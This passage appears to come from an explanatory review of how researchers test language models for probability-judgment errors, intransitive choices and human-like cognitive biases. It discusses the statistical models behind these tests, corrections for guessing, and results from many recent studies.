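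Noise is an even less likely explanation for Jev's errors in another test. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) asked Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 runs of the original question but wrongly in all 500 runs of an edited version, where it gave the right answer a probability of only 2% to 3%. Noise that pulls answers toward 50% would make Jev less certain, not confidently wrong.

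*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested several current models on short character sketches. One described Tomasz, who hikes every weekend and keeps a list of the birds he sees. The models judged how likely he was to drive a long-haul truck, and how likely he was to drive a truck and belong to a birdwatching club. They gave these probabilities either in separate calls or all together in a single call. Jhang then subtracted the probability of the less likely part from that of the combined statement. This difference was higher in separate calls than in the single call, by 2.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and about 3.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

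A pull toward the middle could produce a difference of this size. If the combined statement is truly 20 points less probable, d = 1/12 shrinks the gap to 16.7 points, a change of 3.3. This explanation works only if the pull is weaker when the model answers everything in one call. Jhang notes that a single call also makes the logical rule easier to see, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. The identity Jhang calculated from the four probabilities can't measure the pull either, because it was the balanced one, which equals zero under both accounts.

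Counting conjunction fallacies is a poor way to detect this bias. *OptimismBench* (2026) found none in English for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini Flash 3, and rates of 5% and 10% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large. But a model that always moves its answers one-sixth of the way toward 50% would never commit the fallacy either, because its answers stay in the right order. An identity with an extra positive term would reveal the bias.

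Some evidence suggests that models' internal representations contain more coherent probabilities than their written answers do. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) extracted coherent estimates from these representations, and suggests that writing a probability as text may lose information. This would fit any account in which the distortion occurs late in the process. However, the method required the extracted estimates to obey rules of probability, so their coherence is partly a result of the method.

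### Quantum-like accounts

Some psychologists explain the same human errors with the mathematics of quantum mechanics, without claiming that the brain is a quantum device. These models represent a belief as an arrow of length 1 and give each yes-or-no question its own pair of perpendicular axes. The probability of answering "yes" is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto the "yes" axis. Answering moves the arrow onto the axis for the chosen answer, so answering one question can change the answer to the next.

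In the best-known example of the conjunction fallacy, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and rate "feminist and bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller". Suppose her description puts the arrow 60° from the "bank teller" axis, with the "feminist" axis halfway between. The probability of "bank teller" is then cos² 60° = 25%. If people consider "feminist" first, the probability of "yes" to both is cos² 30° × cos² 30° = 56%, which produces the fallacy. If they consider "bank teller" first, it is cos² 60° × cos² 30° = 19%.

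The theory therefore predicts a strong effect of question order. It also predicts that the chance of giving the same answer to both questions, yes twice or no twice, does not depend on the order. In this example it is 75% either way. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2016) reports that this second prediction, known as the QQ equality, held in earlier work on about 70 national surveys, but that the simplest quantum-like models failed another test on most of the available data.

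The same researchers, Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, then asked people the two questions in both orders, for Linda and for several similar stories. The results, published in *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2018), contradicted the predictions of quantum-like models. This is a serious problem for these models because they cannot produce the fallacy without an order effect. Zhu and colleagues add that the noise model has matched people's answers better on identities such as P(A and not B) + P(A and B) − P(A).

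Even a clear order effect would not show that judgments follow quantum rules. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) shows that classical models can produce both order effects and conjunction fallacies if answering one question changes the state that determines the next answer. A language model's earlier answers become part of its prompt, so an order effect within one conversation would have an obvious classical explanation.

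## Testing whether inconsistent choices come from one noisy ranking

In many tasks, a model chooses between options instead of giving a probability. For example, developers use models to judge which of two answers is better, and researchers use moral dilemmas to study models' values. As with probabilities, an investigator can check whether the choices are consistent without knowing which are right. If a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, no ranking of the three fits all its choices.

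The model may have one ranking and sometimes slip, or it may use different rankings on different runs. A heuristic can also produce a cycle with no noise at all. In 1969 Amos Tversky tested people on gambles like these:

- A: a 7/24 chance of $5.00
- B: an 8/24 chance of $4.75
- C: a 9/24 chance of $4.50

Suppose someone takes the better odds unless the probabilities differ by less than 5 percentage points, in which case they take the larger prize. The chances of winning A and B differ by about 4 points, as do those of B and C, so this person chooses A over B and B over C. The chances of winning A and C differ by about 8 points, so the person always chooses C over A.

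### One ranking with noise

In a random utility model, each option has a fixed score. Every time the chooser compares two options, random noise changes both scores, and the option with the higher total wins. The best-known version is the Bradley-Terry model, in which options with scores a and b give

P(A over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

Under this formula, odds multiply. If A beats B 70% of the time (odds of 7 to 3) and B beats C 80% of the time (4 to 1), A must beat C about 90% of the time (28 to 3). Asking about each pair once would still produce a cycle about 11% of the time. Majority votes can also form a cycle. If three options are exactly tied and the investigator takes the majority of an odd number of runs for each pair, this happens 25% of the time.

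Other random utility models replace 90% with a different figure. But if the noise is independent and equally variable for every option, they all satisfy strong stochastic transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C, each with a probability of at least 0.5, then A must beat C with a probability at least as high as the larger of the two. If those probabilities are 0.7 and 0.8, A must beat C with a probability of at least 0.8. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only 0.5. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) also discusses a moderate version, which requires 0.7 in this example.

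### Several consistent rankings can make a cycle

Suppose a model uses each of three rankings in a third of its runs: A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A is above B in two of the three rankings, B is above C in two, and C is above A in two, so the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a probability of 2/3. These combined choices form a cycle even though each ranking is consistent. Majority voting can produce the same kind of cycle, known as Condorcet's paradox.

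Mixing rankings can't explain every cycle. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so for any mixture

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

Three preferences of 2/3 just reach this limit. Tversky's gambles, with three preferences of 1, would exceed it.

The table shows the lowest probability of choosing A over C that each model of choice allows, given the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C. Under the high certainty model, at least 90% of the choices on every pair must follow the same ranking.

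| Model of choice | What can vary | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.7 and 0.8 | 0.95 and 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Noise of one particular kind | Exactly 0.69 | Exactly 0.90 | Exactly 0.997 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | Noise around one ranking | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | Errors in up to half of choices | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| High certainty | Errors in up to 10% of choices | Ruled out | Ruled out | 0.9 |
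| Mixture of rankings | The ranking itself | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A mixture allows more patterns of choice than weak stochastic transitivity when preferences are weak and fewer when they are strong, so a model can pass either test and fail the other.

### Seven models and four tasks

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether a single noisy ranking could explain the choices of seven open-weight models. The models had to say which of two US cities had more people, which of two isotopes had the longer half-life, which of two jokes was funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each task had 50 items. The researchers asked about every pair in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

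They measured how far each set of three items fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. For example, probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 fall short by 0.2. They then averaged the shortfalls over all 19,600 sets.

To find out how large a shortfall chance would produce, they calculated each item's average win rate and fitted a curve that predicts the result of a comparison from the gap between two items' rates. The curve could have any shape as long as a larger gap never made the stronger item less likely to win. They then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from this curve.

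The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones for every model and task, even when the researchers analysed each combination of wording and order separately. Mixing wordings or a simple preference for the first option therefore can't explain the result. The excess varied greatly. In a typical condition it was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is too small to matter in practice.

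Labels are harder to rule out. In Chawla and colleagues' published procedure, the program draws two letters as labels for each pair and keeps them for all of that pair's runs. If a model favours certain letters, its choices in some pairs would consistently lean towards one option, in a pattern that would not fit any ranking. Drawing new letters for every run would avoid this problem.

The test also assumes independent noise. Suppose joke B is joke A with a typo, and joke C is unrelated. A model may choose A over B nearly every time, but choose either of them over C only 55% of the time, because its rating of C relative to both varies from run to run. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the model always ranks A above B and has a stable overall order. The results therefore rule out one ranking with independent, equally variable noise, but not one ranking with other kinds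 of noise.

### How many rankings?

The researchers next fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. In this model, each choice uses ranking k with probability πₖ. The chooser then flips a fair coin in a share αₖ of cases and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B, using ranking k) = αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ),

where a and b are the scores in that ranking. The effective number of rankings is exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), which is 2 for two equally common rankings and close to 1 if one ranking dominates.

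| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | Half-lives | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 3.0* | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

(An asterisk marks a fit that did not settle reliably. In simulations, the method was also less accurate when there were really five rankings.)

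The human answers to the car dilemmas gave 2.6 effective rankings. The most common (59%) favored children and pregnant women, while another (26%) favored doctors, executives and other high-status people who obeyed the law. Gemma 4's single ranking resembled the first. The human answers came from many people, so the different rankings may belong to different people.

For factual questions, Chawla and colleagues interpret the extra rankings as confusion about particular items. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its most common one. A model could produce this pattern by being unsure about a single city, without having several complete rankings. Suppose it always ranks the other cities in the same order, but places Denver third in 40% of runs and 41st in the rest. It would always choose the city it ranks fourth over the one it ranks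 twentieth, and would choose the twentieth over Denver 60% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires it to choose the fourth over Denver every time, but it would do so only 60% of the time. Two rankings would describe these choices well.

The mixture does not explain some of the inconsistencies. OLMo 3 had an excess shortfall of 7.7 points on half-lives, one of the largest in the study, yet the method found only one ranking. Gemma 4's choices on the car dilemmas also failed the test for a single ranking, and the method again found only one.

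The researchers tested the mixture by hiding all answers for a fifth of the pairs and predicting them from the rest. The mixture generally predicted the hidden answers as well as or better than a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. It gained little or nothing on jokes and city populations, even though the method had found several rankings for most models on both tasks. Better predictions support the mixture as a description of behaviour, but they don't show that a model contains separate rankings and selects one before it answers. The researchers make no claim about the mechanism.

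### Why other studies reached different results

An earlier benchmark found far fewer violations. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on five sets of gambles, including Tversky's. It compared two versions of transitivity, weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of rankings, with a model that allowed any choice probabilities. Only 11 of 600 comparisons gave substantial evidence against transitivity. Ten of these were against the mixture, and all 11 involved models trained for chat or instructions.

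These standards are more permissive than strong stochastic transitivity, and each set had only five gambles. The researchers also combined both orders of each pair, so a model that always picked the first gamble would split its 20 answers evenly on every pair. An even split on all ten pairs in a set would favour the mixture over unrestricted choice by roughly 19 to 1, so support for the mixture may mean only that a model had no preference between the gambles.

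Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, applied three of the standards in the table to newer models, tested between January and April 2026. The models read two short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as cheating in a race and throwing a cat across a room, and chose the worse one. Each set of descriptions contained violations of seven moral principles. Six sets, two orders and five models gave 60 sets of choices to test.

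| Model | Weak transitivity | High certainty | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 | 5 |
| All five models | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

The researchers read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" from each model, with reasoning switched off, so random sampling can't explain the failures. But the mixture test counts even a tiny violation as a failure. If a model chooses A over B and B over C with a probability of 0.999 each, and A over C with 0.99, it fails by 0.008 even though it almost always follows one ranking. The 13 passes therefore don't show how inconsistent the other 47 sets were.

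Reversing the order of the descriptions had a larger effect, changing the ranking or which choices violated transitivity in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least serious in the other.

This instability was no longer visible when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets. Four of the five models then passed both the weak test and the mixture test, with similar rankings. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the mixture test on the average despite failing it on each of the 12 sets. Averaging can also create a cycle. Suppose the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set fits one ranking, but the averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

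### Temperature can change the result

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) proves that when a model answers with a single token, random sampling is equivalent to a random utility model. The model gives each possible token a score, and the temperature sets the amount of noise. The equivalence holds only within one prompt. Comparing A with B and B with C takes two prompts, and the model may score B differently in each. The equivalence therefore doesn't guarantee transitivity, which has to be tested.

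In the paper's own tests, twelve models chose between investments with different returns and risks, and their choices were almost perfectly transitive. But changing an option's position or adding a clearly worse option could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another.

Temperature can change the result of the mixture test because halving it squares the odds. In the cycle with three preferences of 2/3, the odds are 2 to 1. Halving the temperature makes them 4 to 1, which raises each probability to 0.8 and the sum from 2 to 2.4. The same model would pass the test at a temperature of 1 and fail it at 0.5. For single-token answers, temperature doesn't affect whether a model satisfies weak or strong stochastic transitivity, because it never changes which of two choice probabilities is larger or whether a probability is above one half.

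### Separating slips from changes of preference

All these tests use the overall share of choices for each pair, which can hide what happens on individual occasions. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on 8 days, and has the opposite three preferences on 12 days. Each preference in the more common cycle then has a share of 60%, and the three add up to 1.8. This is below the limit of 2, so a mixture of consistent rankings fits perfectly, even though the person's choices were inconsistent every day. Birnbaum (2013) uses this example in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* to criticise tests based on overall shares. The criticism includes the tests in *Transitivity of Preferences*, where Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that there is no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences in individual people.

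Psychologists' true-and-error model addresses this by asking every question twice in each block, usually with unrelated questions in between. It assumes that true preferences stay the same within a block but may change between blocks. If a person gives two different answers to the same question in one block, at least one must be a slip. With a slip rate of e, the share of mismatched answers is

2e(1 − e).

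Two of Birnbaum's examples show how this helps, here as two imaginary models that each answer a question twice in 100 blocks:

| | A both times | A, then B | B, then A | B both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model H | 16 | 24 | 24 | 36 |
| Model J | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

Both models choose B 60% of the time. Model H's two answers differ in 48% of blocks, which gives a slip rate of 40% and fits a constant preference for B. Model J's differ in only 20%, which gives a slip rate of 11%. Its true preference must therefore change between blocks, with B preferred in about 63% of them. The data can also contradict the statistical model, for example if "A, then B" is much more common than "B, then A".

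Three pairs allow eight patterns of true preferences, two of which are cycles. The investigator estimates how common each pattern is and how often the chooser slips on each pair, then checks whether excluding the cycles worsens the fit. In Birnbaum's simulated test with 200 blocks, excluding them raised the measure of misfit from 11.5 to 108.3, so slips alone could not explain the cycles. Schramm (2020), in *The individual true and error model*, warns that the method needs a lot of data and that its standard statistical tests often miss real cycles. He recommends Bayesian methods, which use the data more efficiently.

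No published study appears to have applied the true-and-error model to language models. *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison* (Li, 2025) comes closest. It estimates error rates for six models by having them compare each pair of texts in both orders. But Li assumes that each model has one fixed ranking, so a genuine change of preference would count as an error.

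Applying the method to a language model would require deciding what counts as a block. Separate calls share no memory, so a model that picked a new ranking for every call would look like Model H, and the method would wrongly treat all its variation as slips. Asking all the questions in one conversation creates the opposite problem, because the model may repeat its earlier answers.

One solution would be to run every pair many times under each wording or persona and analyze each wording or persona separately. Suppose three wordings each lead a model to follow a different one of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, with 5% slips. In the combined data, the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 65% of the time, but within each wording it follows a single ranking 95% of the time on every pair. If the 65% cycle instead appears within every wording, changes in wording cannot be the cause.

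## Comparing a model's errors with known human fallacies

Model A's stable wrong answer to the bat puzzle, "30 days", is a common human mistake. Consistency tests cannot distinguish it from Model C's equally stable "10 days", so an investigator compares a model's wrong answers with those that people give, or with those that a theory of human reasoning predicts.

### Sorting the answers

The usual method is to code each answer twice, once for whether it is correct and once for whether it is human-like. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, used these categories:

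| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | Right answer with sound reasoning | The error that the task was designed to reveal |
| Not human-like | Right answer with faulty reasoning | Any other wrong answer |

In one study, seven models from 2023 did twelve tasks from psychology, including the Linda problem and the Wason selection task. Each model did each task ten times, which gave 120 answers per model.

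| Model | Correct | Human-like error | Other error | Human-like share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81% | 4% | 15% | 22% |
| Claude 2 | 65% | 13% | 22% | 37% |
| Bard | 59% | 8% | 33% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33% | 22% | 44% | 33% |
| Llama 2 13B | 24% | 3% | 70% | 5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22% | 17% | 61% | 22% |
| Llama 2 70B | 20% | 0% | 38% | 0% |

(The first three percentages can add up to less than 100% because models sometimes gave no answer. Llama 2 70B did this 42% of the time.)

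For every model, most errors were not the ones people make. GPT-3.5 made human-like errors most often, in 21.7% of its answers. Another 40.8% were wrong in other ways, and 3.3% were wrong despite correct reasoning.

The "human-like" label also covers good reasoning, so the share of errors that are human-like is more informative than the share of all answers that are. By this coding, 73% of GPT-4's answers were human-like, but only 4% were human-like errors.

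Coders also have to decide whether to judge the final answer or the reasoning. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times out of three. Many people think it makes no difference because they assume the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the prize. Llama 2 7B gave the same answer, but its reasoning was that staying would lose and switching would win. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi use this as an example of an answer that is neither correct nor human-like. A coder who looked only at the final answer might have classified it as a human-like error.

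The comparison also assumes that the human errors are not just noise. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found some support for this on everyday causal questions, where people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again.

### Preferences and beliefs

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024 on 16 questions, with 100 responses to each. Six questions were about preferences, such as which gamble to take, and ten were about beliefs, such as how likely an event is given some evidence. The team classed each answer as rational, human-like or other, where "human-like" meant the most common irrational response among people.

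One preference question has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both parts, the choice is between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first part and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues coded this pattern as human-like, and taking the certain amount both times as rational. They coded gambling both times as "other", although it is just as consistent.

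The largest recent model from each of four companies gave these results:

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Newer and larger models tended to be more human-like on preference questions and more rational on belief questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers on two belief questions, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on ten. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computation help them answer belief questions correctly, but they did not test either explanation. The training data may also have included these well-known questions.

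A forecasting task avoids this problem because it uses newly generated numbers. The models were given a chart of a series in which each value equals a fixed share of the previous one plus a random change. If the share is 0.4 and the latest value is 20, the best forecast is 8. People tend to forecast as if the share were higher, such as 0.7, which would give 14. The smaller models made the same kind of error. The larger ones were nearly correct one step ahead but, like people, made the error five steps ahead.

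However, the larger models made more biased one-step forecasts when they were told the general form of the equation behind the series and that the share was between 0 and 1. The same information had no effect on people in the original experiment. A model's error can therefore resemble a human one but respond differently to a change in the task.

### How many biased answers would chance produce?

If a question has two options and one of them counts as biased, a model that answers at random will look biased half the time. This chance rate depends on the question's format. The two-part gamble above has four possible pairs of answers, so random choice would produce 25% rational, 25% human-like and 50% other pairs. The Wason task has 16 possible selections from its four cards, so a random answer would rarely match the usual human mistake.

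Suppose a share o of a model's answers look biased, and a random answer would look biased with probability c. A simple correction is

corrected rate = (o − c) / (1 − c).

If 70% of answers to two-option questions look biased, the corrected rate is (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5 = 40%. At least this share of answers must come from something other than even guessing. The model could be guessing on the other 60%, which would produce 30% that look biased and 30% that don't. But if the model never guesses, the whole 70% could be due to bias, so the true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

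This matters for *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), which tested 45 models for eight biases and collected more than 2.8 million responses. The average share of a model's answers that were consistent with a bias ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. Some of the published example questions have two options and others have three, and sometimes two of the three count as biased. The table shows how much the correction depends on these differences.

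| Observed rate | One of two options is biased | One of three | Two of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.8% | Below chance | Below chance | Below chance |
| 57.3% | 15% | 36% | Below chance |

The highest rate in the survey could therefore come mostly from guessing. A rate below chance doesn't prove that a model is unbiased, because it may answer most questions correctly and give biased answers to the rest. The 17.8% rate for o4-mini could come entirely from bias, or entirely from guessing on about 36% of two-option questions.

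Guessing could also explain part of the survey's finding that larger models are less biased. If larger models can answer more of the questions and so guess less often, they will give fewer biased answers even if they are just as susceptible to the bias.

Some results are too far above chance to come from guessing evenly among the options. Gemma 2 9B gave the biased answer to 84% of the framing questions, which test whether the presentation of the same information changes a choice. If these questions had two options each, the rate corrected for guessing is 68%. But the model may still not make these errors for the same reason people do. In one example, the user must choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first is better, because 89% of their patients survive. People may choose the second because "success" sounds better than "mortality", but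 a model that picks the larger number would also choose the second.

The correction assumes that a guessing model chooses each option equally often, so the investigator should shuffle the options in case the model prefers a position. Adding an irrelevant wrong option also helps estimate the effect of guessing. If a model gives the tempting answer in 30% of runs and the irrelevant one in 10%, guessing would explain about 10 points of the 30, and the other 20 need another explanation. Knipper and colleagues had a category for unrelated answers, but their score counts these as resisting the bias, so a model that misunderstands a question can look less biased.

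### Comparing answers with and without the cue

Another way to deal with guessing is to ask each question twice, with and without the cue that is supposed to cause the bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) did this for 30 biases and 20 models. In one example, a marketing manager has to choose what percentage of a budget to spend on promoting a new service, from eleven options between 0% and 100%. One version first asks whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%. Someone influenced by this number, which psychologists call an anchor, will choose a higher percentage.

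The score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, and is positive if the answer moves in the direction expected of people. The researchers included an imaginary model that chose at random, and its average score was about zero because its positive and negative scores cancelled out. When they ignored the signs, the random model scored 0.54, while the 20 real models averaged 0.36. Noise looks like a strong bias when the signs are ignored because two random choices from eleven options are usually some distance apart.

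Keeping the signs can also show that a model moves in the opposite direction from people. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on 30 of these items, with ten runs of each version. Of six biases, only anchoring moved the models in the human direction. On four others, all seven models leaned the opposite way, though with five items per bias the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing.

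This is surprising, because framing was one of the strongest human-like biases in the earlier study, with an average score of 0.41. The models may have changed, or the five framing items may be unrepresentative. The two studies also calculated their scores differently. A mistake in scoring a reversed answer scale would look the same as a real reversal, so it helps to read some of the raw answers. If the result holds up, it shows that models can be sensitive to an irrelevant cue without sharing the human bias.

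### Predicting a particular wrong answer

A more demanding test uses a theory that predicts exactly which wrong answer people will give, such as the Erotetic Theory of Reasoning, developed by the philosopher Philipp Koralus and colleagues. According to the theory, people treat information as raising a question with several possible answers, and use new information to narrow them down. This saves effort, but people may rule out an answer that is still possible.

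Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, illustrate this with a card problem:

- Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.
- Does it follow that Mary has an ace?

It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace. John could have a queen and a fourth player a jack, while Sally also has a king. Both statements would then be true even if Mary had no ace. But in earlier experiments, about 60% of people said it followed.

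According to the theory, the first statement makes people consider two possibilities, one with an ace and a king and the other with a queen and a jack. The second statement mentions a king, which matches the first possibility, so people keep that one, drop the other, and conclude that Mary has an ace. They can avoid the error by asking a further question, such as whether John might have the queen, which brings back the possibility they dropped.

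The theory also predicts that the order of the statements matters. Someone who first learns that Sally has a king has no possibilities to narrow down yet. When they then read the either-or statement, they are more likely to keep both halves in mind.

### Testing the theory on 38 models

Richardson and colleagues used a computer version of the theory to generate 383 new problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy. They set the problems in invented situations, so models could not rely on memory or general knowledge. In one, an alchemist studies two substances, cosmic dust and vital mercury. Either the dust is "transmuting" and the mercury "time-bending", or the dust is "immortality-granting" and the mercury "spirit-affecting". The alchemist then learns that the dust is immortality-granting. The predicted fallacy is to conclude that the mercury is spirit-affecting.

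The prompt asked what, if anything, followed and gave no options, so a model was much less likely to produce the predicted fallacy by guessing than in a two-option test. Another model translated each answer into logical notation, and a program checked whether the answer was correct and, if not, whether the theory predicted the error.

The researchers compared the results with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Higher-rated models tended to have a larger share of predicted fallacies among their wrong answers (rank correlation ρ = 0.360, p = 0.0265). Two of the researchers had previously found a similar trend within OpenAI's GPT family.

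This correlation is modest, and a linear fit on the ratings accounts for only about 13% of the variation between models. With 38 models, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.61. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because many of the models came from the same families and are not independent. The newest models in the study were from early 2025, so the trend may not have continued.

The trend also concerns the share of errors that were predicted fallacies, not their number. If one model makes 200 errors, including 40 predicted fallacies, and another makes 100, including 30, the share rises from 20% to 30% even though the number of predicted fallacies falls. In this study, higher-rated models were no more accurate overall, so we might expect them to commit more fallacies in total. The researchers looked for this but found no significant increase.

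Richardson and colleagues say they make no causal claim. They note that stronger models may have learned from more examples of fallacious human reasoning, or that training on human feedback may have made their reasoning more like that of humans. A simpler process could also produce the fallacy. A program that looked for a repeated phrase and copied the text next to it would go from "immortality-granting" to "spirit-affecting" without considering any possibilities.

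Reversing the order of the statements is a better test, because such a program's answers need not depend on the order. When the researchers did this, between 20% and 88% of each model's fallacies became correct answers, including 68% for GPT-4.5, 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20% for Gemma 3 27B. The change was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models.

However, noise could produce some of this effect. If a model commits a fallacy in half its runs of a problem, half of the fallacies would also disappear if the investigator asked again in the original order. The published test statistics match a calculation that subtracts the fallacies corrected by reversal but doesn't add any new ones it caused. For example, GPT-4.5's statistic fits a drop from 25 fallacies to 8. By this measure, random variation would always look like an improvement. A fairer test would repeat the problems in both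 orders and compare the total number of fallacies in each.

Later evidence on order effects is also mixed. On tasks that involved learning from examples, *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that models and people made similar types of errors, but that order effects were weaker and less consistent in models.

### The same choices for a different reason

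A model may respond to a cue as people do, but for a different reason. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested this with choices between a standard product and a more expensive, better one. They drew on a theory in which people first decide what kind of purchase they are making, based on similar past purchases. People then pay more attention to quality if the purchase seems like a treat, and to price if it seems practical.

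Suppose a fancy jar of jam costs $3 more than a standard one and scores 20 points higher for quality. A practical shopper gives each point of quality a weight of 1 and each dollar a weight of 8. The advantage of the fancy jam is then

1 × 20 − 8 × 3 = −4,

so the shopper buys the standard one. If the jam is a treat, the weights might change to 1.2 and 6. The advantage becomes 24 − 18 = 6, and the shopper buys the fancy one. But a shopper could make the same choice without changing the weights at all, by adding a fixed bonus of 10 to anything fancy. That also gives −4 + 10 = 6.

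Changing the price separates the two explanations. If the price of the fancy jam rises by another dollar, its advantage falls by 6 for the shopper whose weights changed and by 8 for the one who added a bonus. Sun and colleagues therefore varied prices and quality across 140,000 trials with 100 products. They used five pairs of cues, such as replacing a product versus considering an upgrade, or paying from a bank account versus paying with a gift card.

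All twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose the better product more often when the cue suggested a treat than when it suggested a practical purchase. On average, they were more than twice as likely to choose it. Earlier studies found an effect in the same direction in people.

The weights did not follow the theory as well. The researchers could estimate them for ten models, which gives 50 combinations of model and cue:

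| Effect of the treat cue | Share of combinations | Share if each direction were a coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive to price, more sensitive to quality (as predicted) | 26% | 25% |
| More sensitive to price, less sensitive to quality | 12% | 25% |
| More sensitive to both, or less sensitive to both | 62% | 50% |

The predicted pattern was about as common as expected by chance. But all of the models preferred lower prices and higher quality under both kinds of cue, so they were not choosing at random. The pattern appeared in six of the ten models when the cue was the type of shop, and in none when the cue was the reason for the purchase.

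Some of the 62% might still fit a weaker version of the theory, which requires only that quality matters more relative to price. For example, if the weight on quality falls from 1 to 0.9 and the weight on price falls from 8 to 6, the shopper becomes less sensitive to both but will pay more for each point of quality. A cue that made a model's choices more or less noisy could also raise or lower both sensitivities together.

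The results gave more support to the first part of the theory, in which people decide what kind of purchase they are making. Cues had the largest effect on products that were neither clearly treats nor clearly practical. This alone is weak evidence, because a fixed shift in log-odds changes the probability most when the chooser is undecided. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises 95% only to 98%. However, the researchers also found a larger effect on undecided models when they measured it in log-odds, which a fixed shift would not produce.

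Sun and colleagues conclude that models and people make these decisions by different mechanisms. This conclusion depends on the theory being right about people, and they did not give people the same questions. They also point out that models may be inferring what the user wants. If someone says a purchase is a treat, recommending the better product may simply be good advice.

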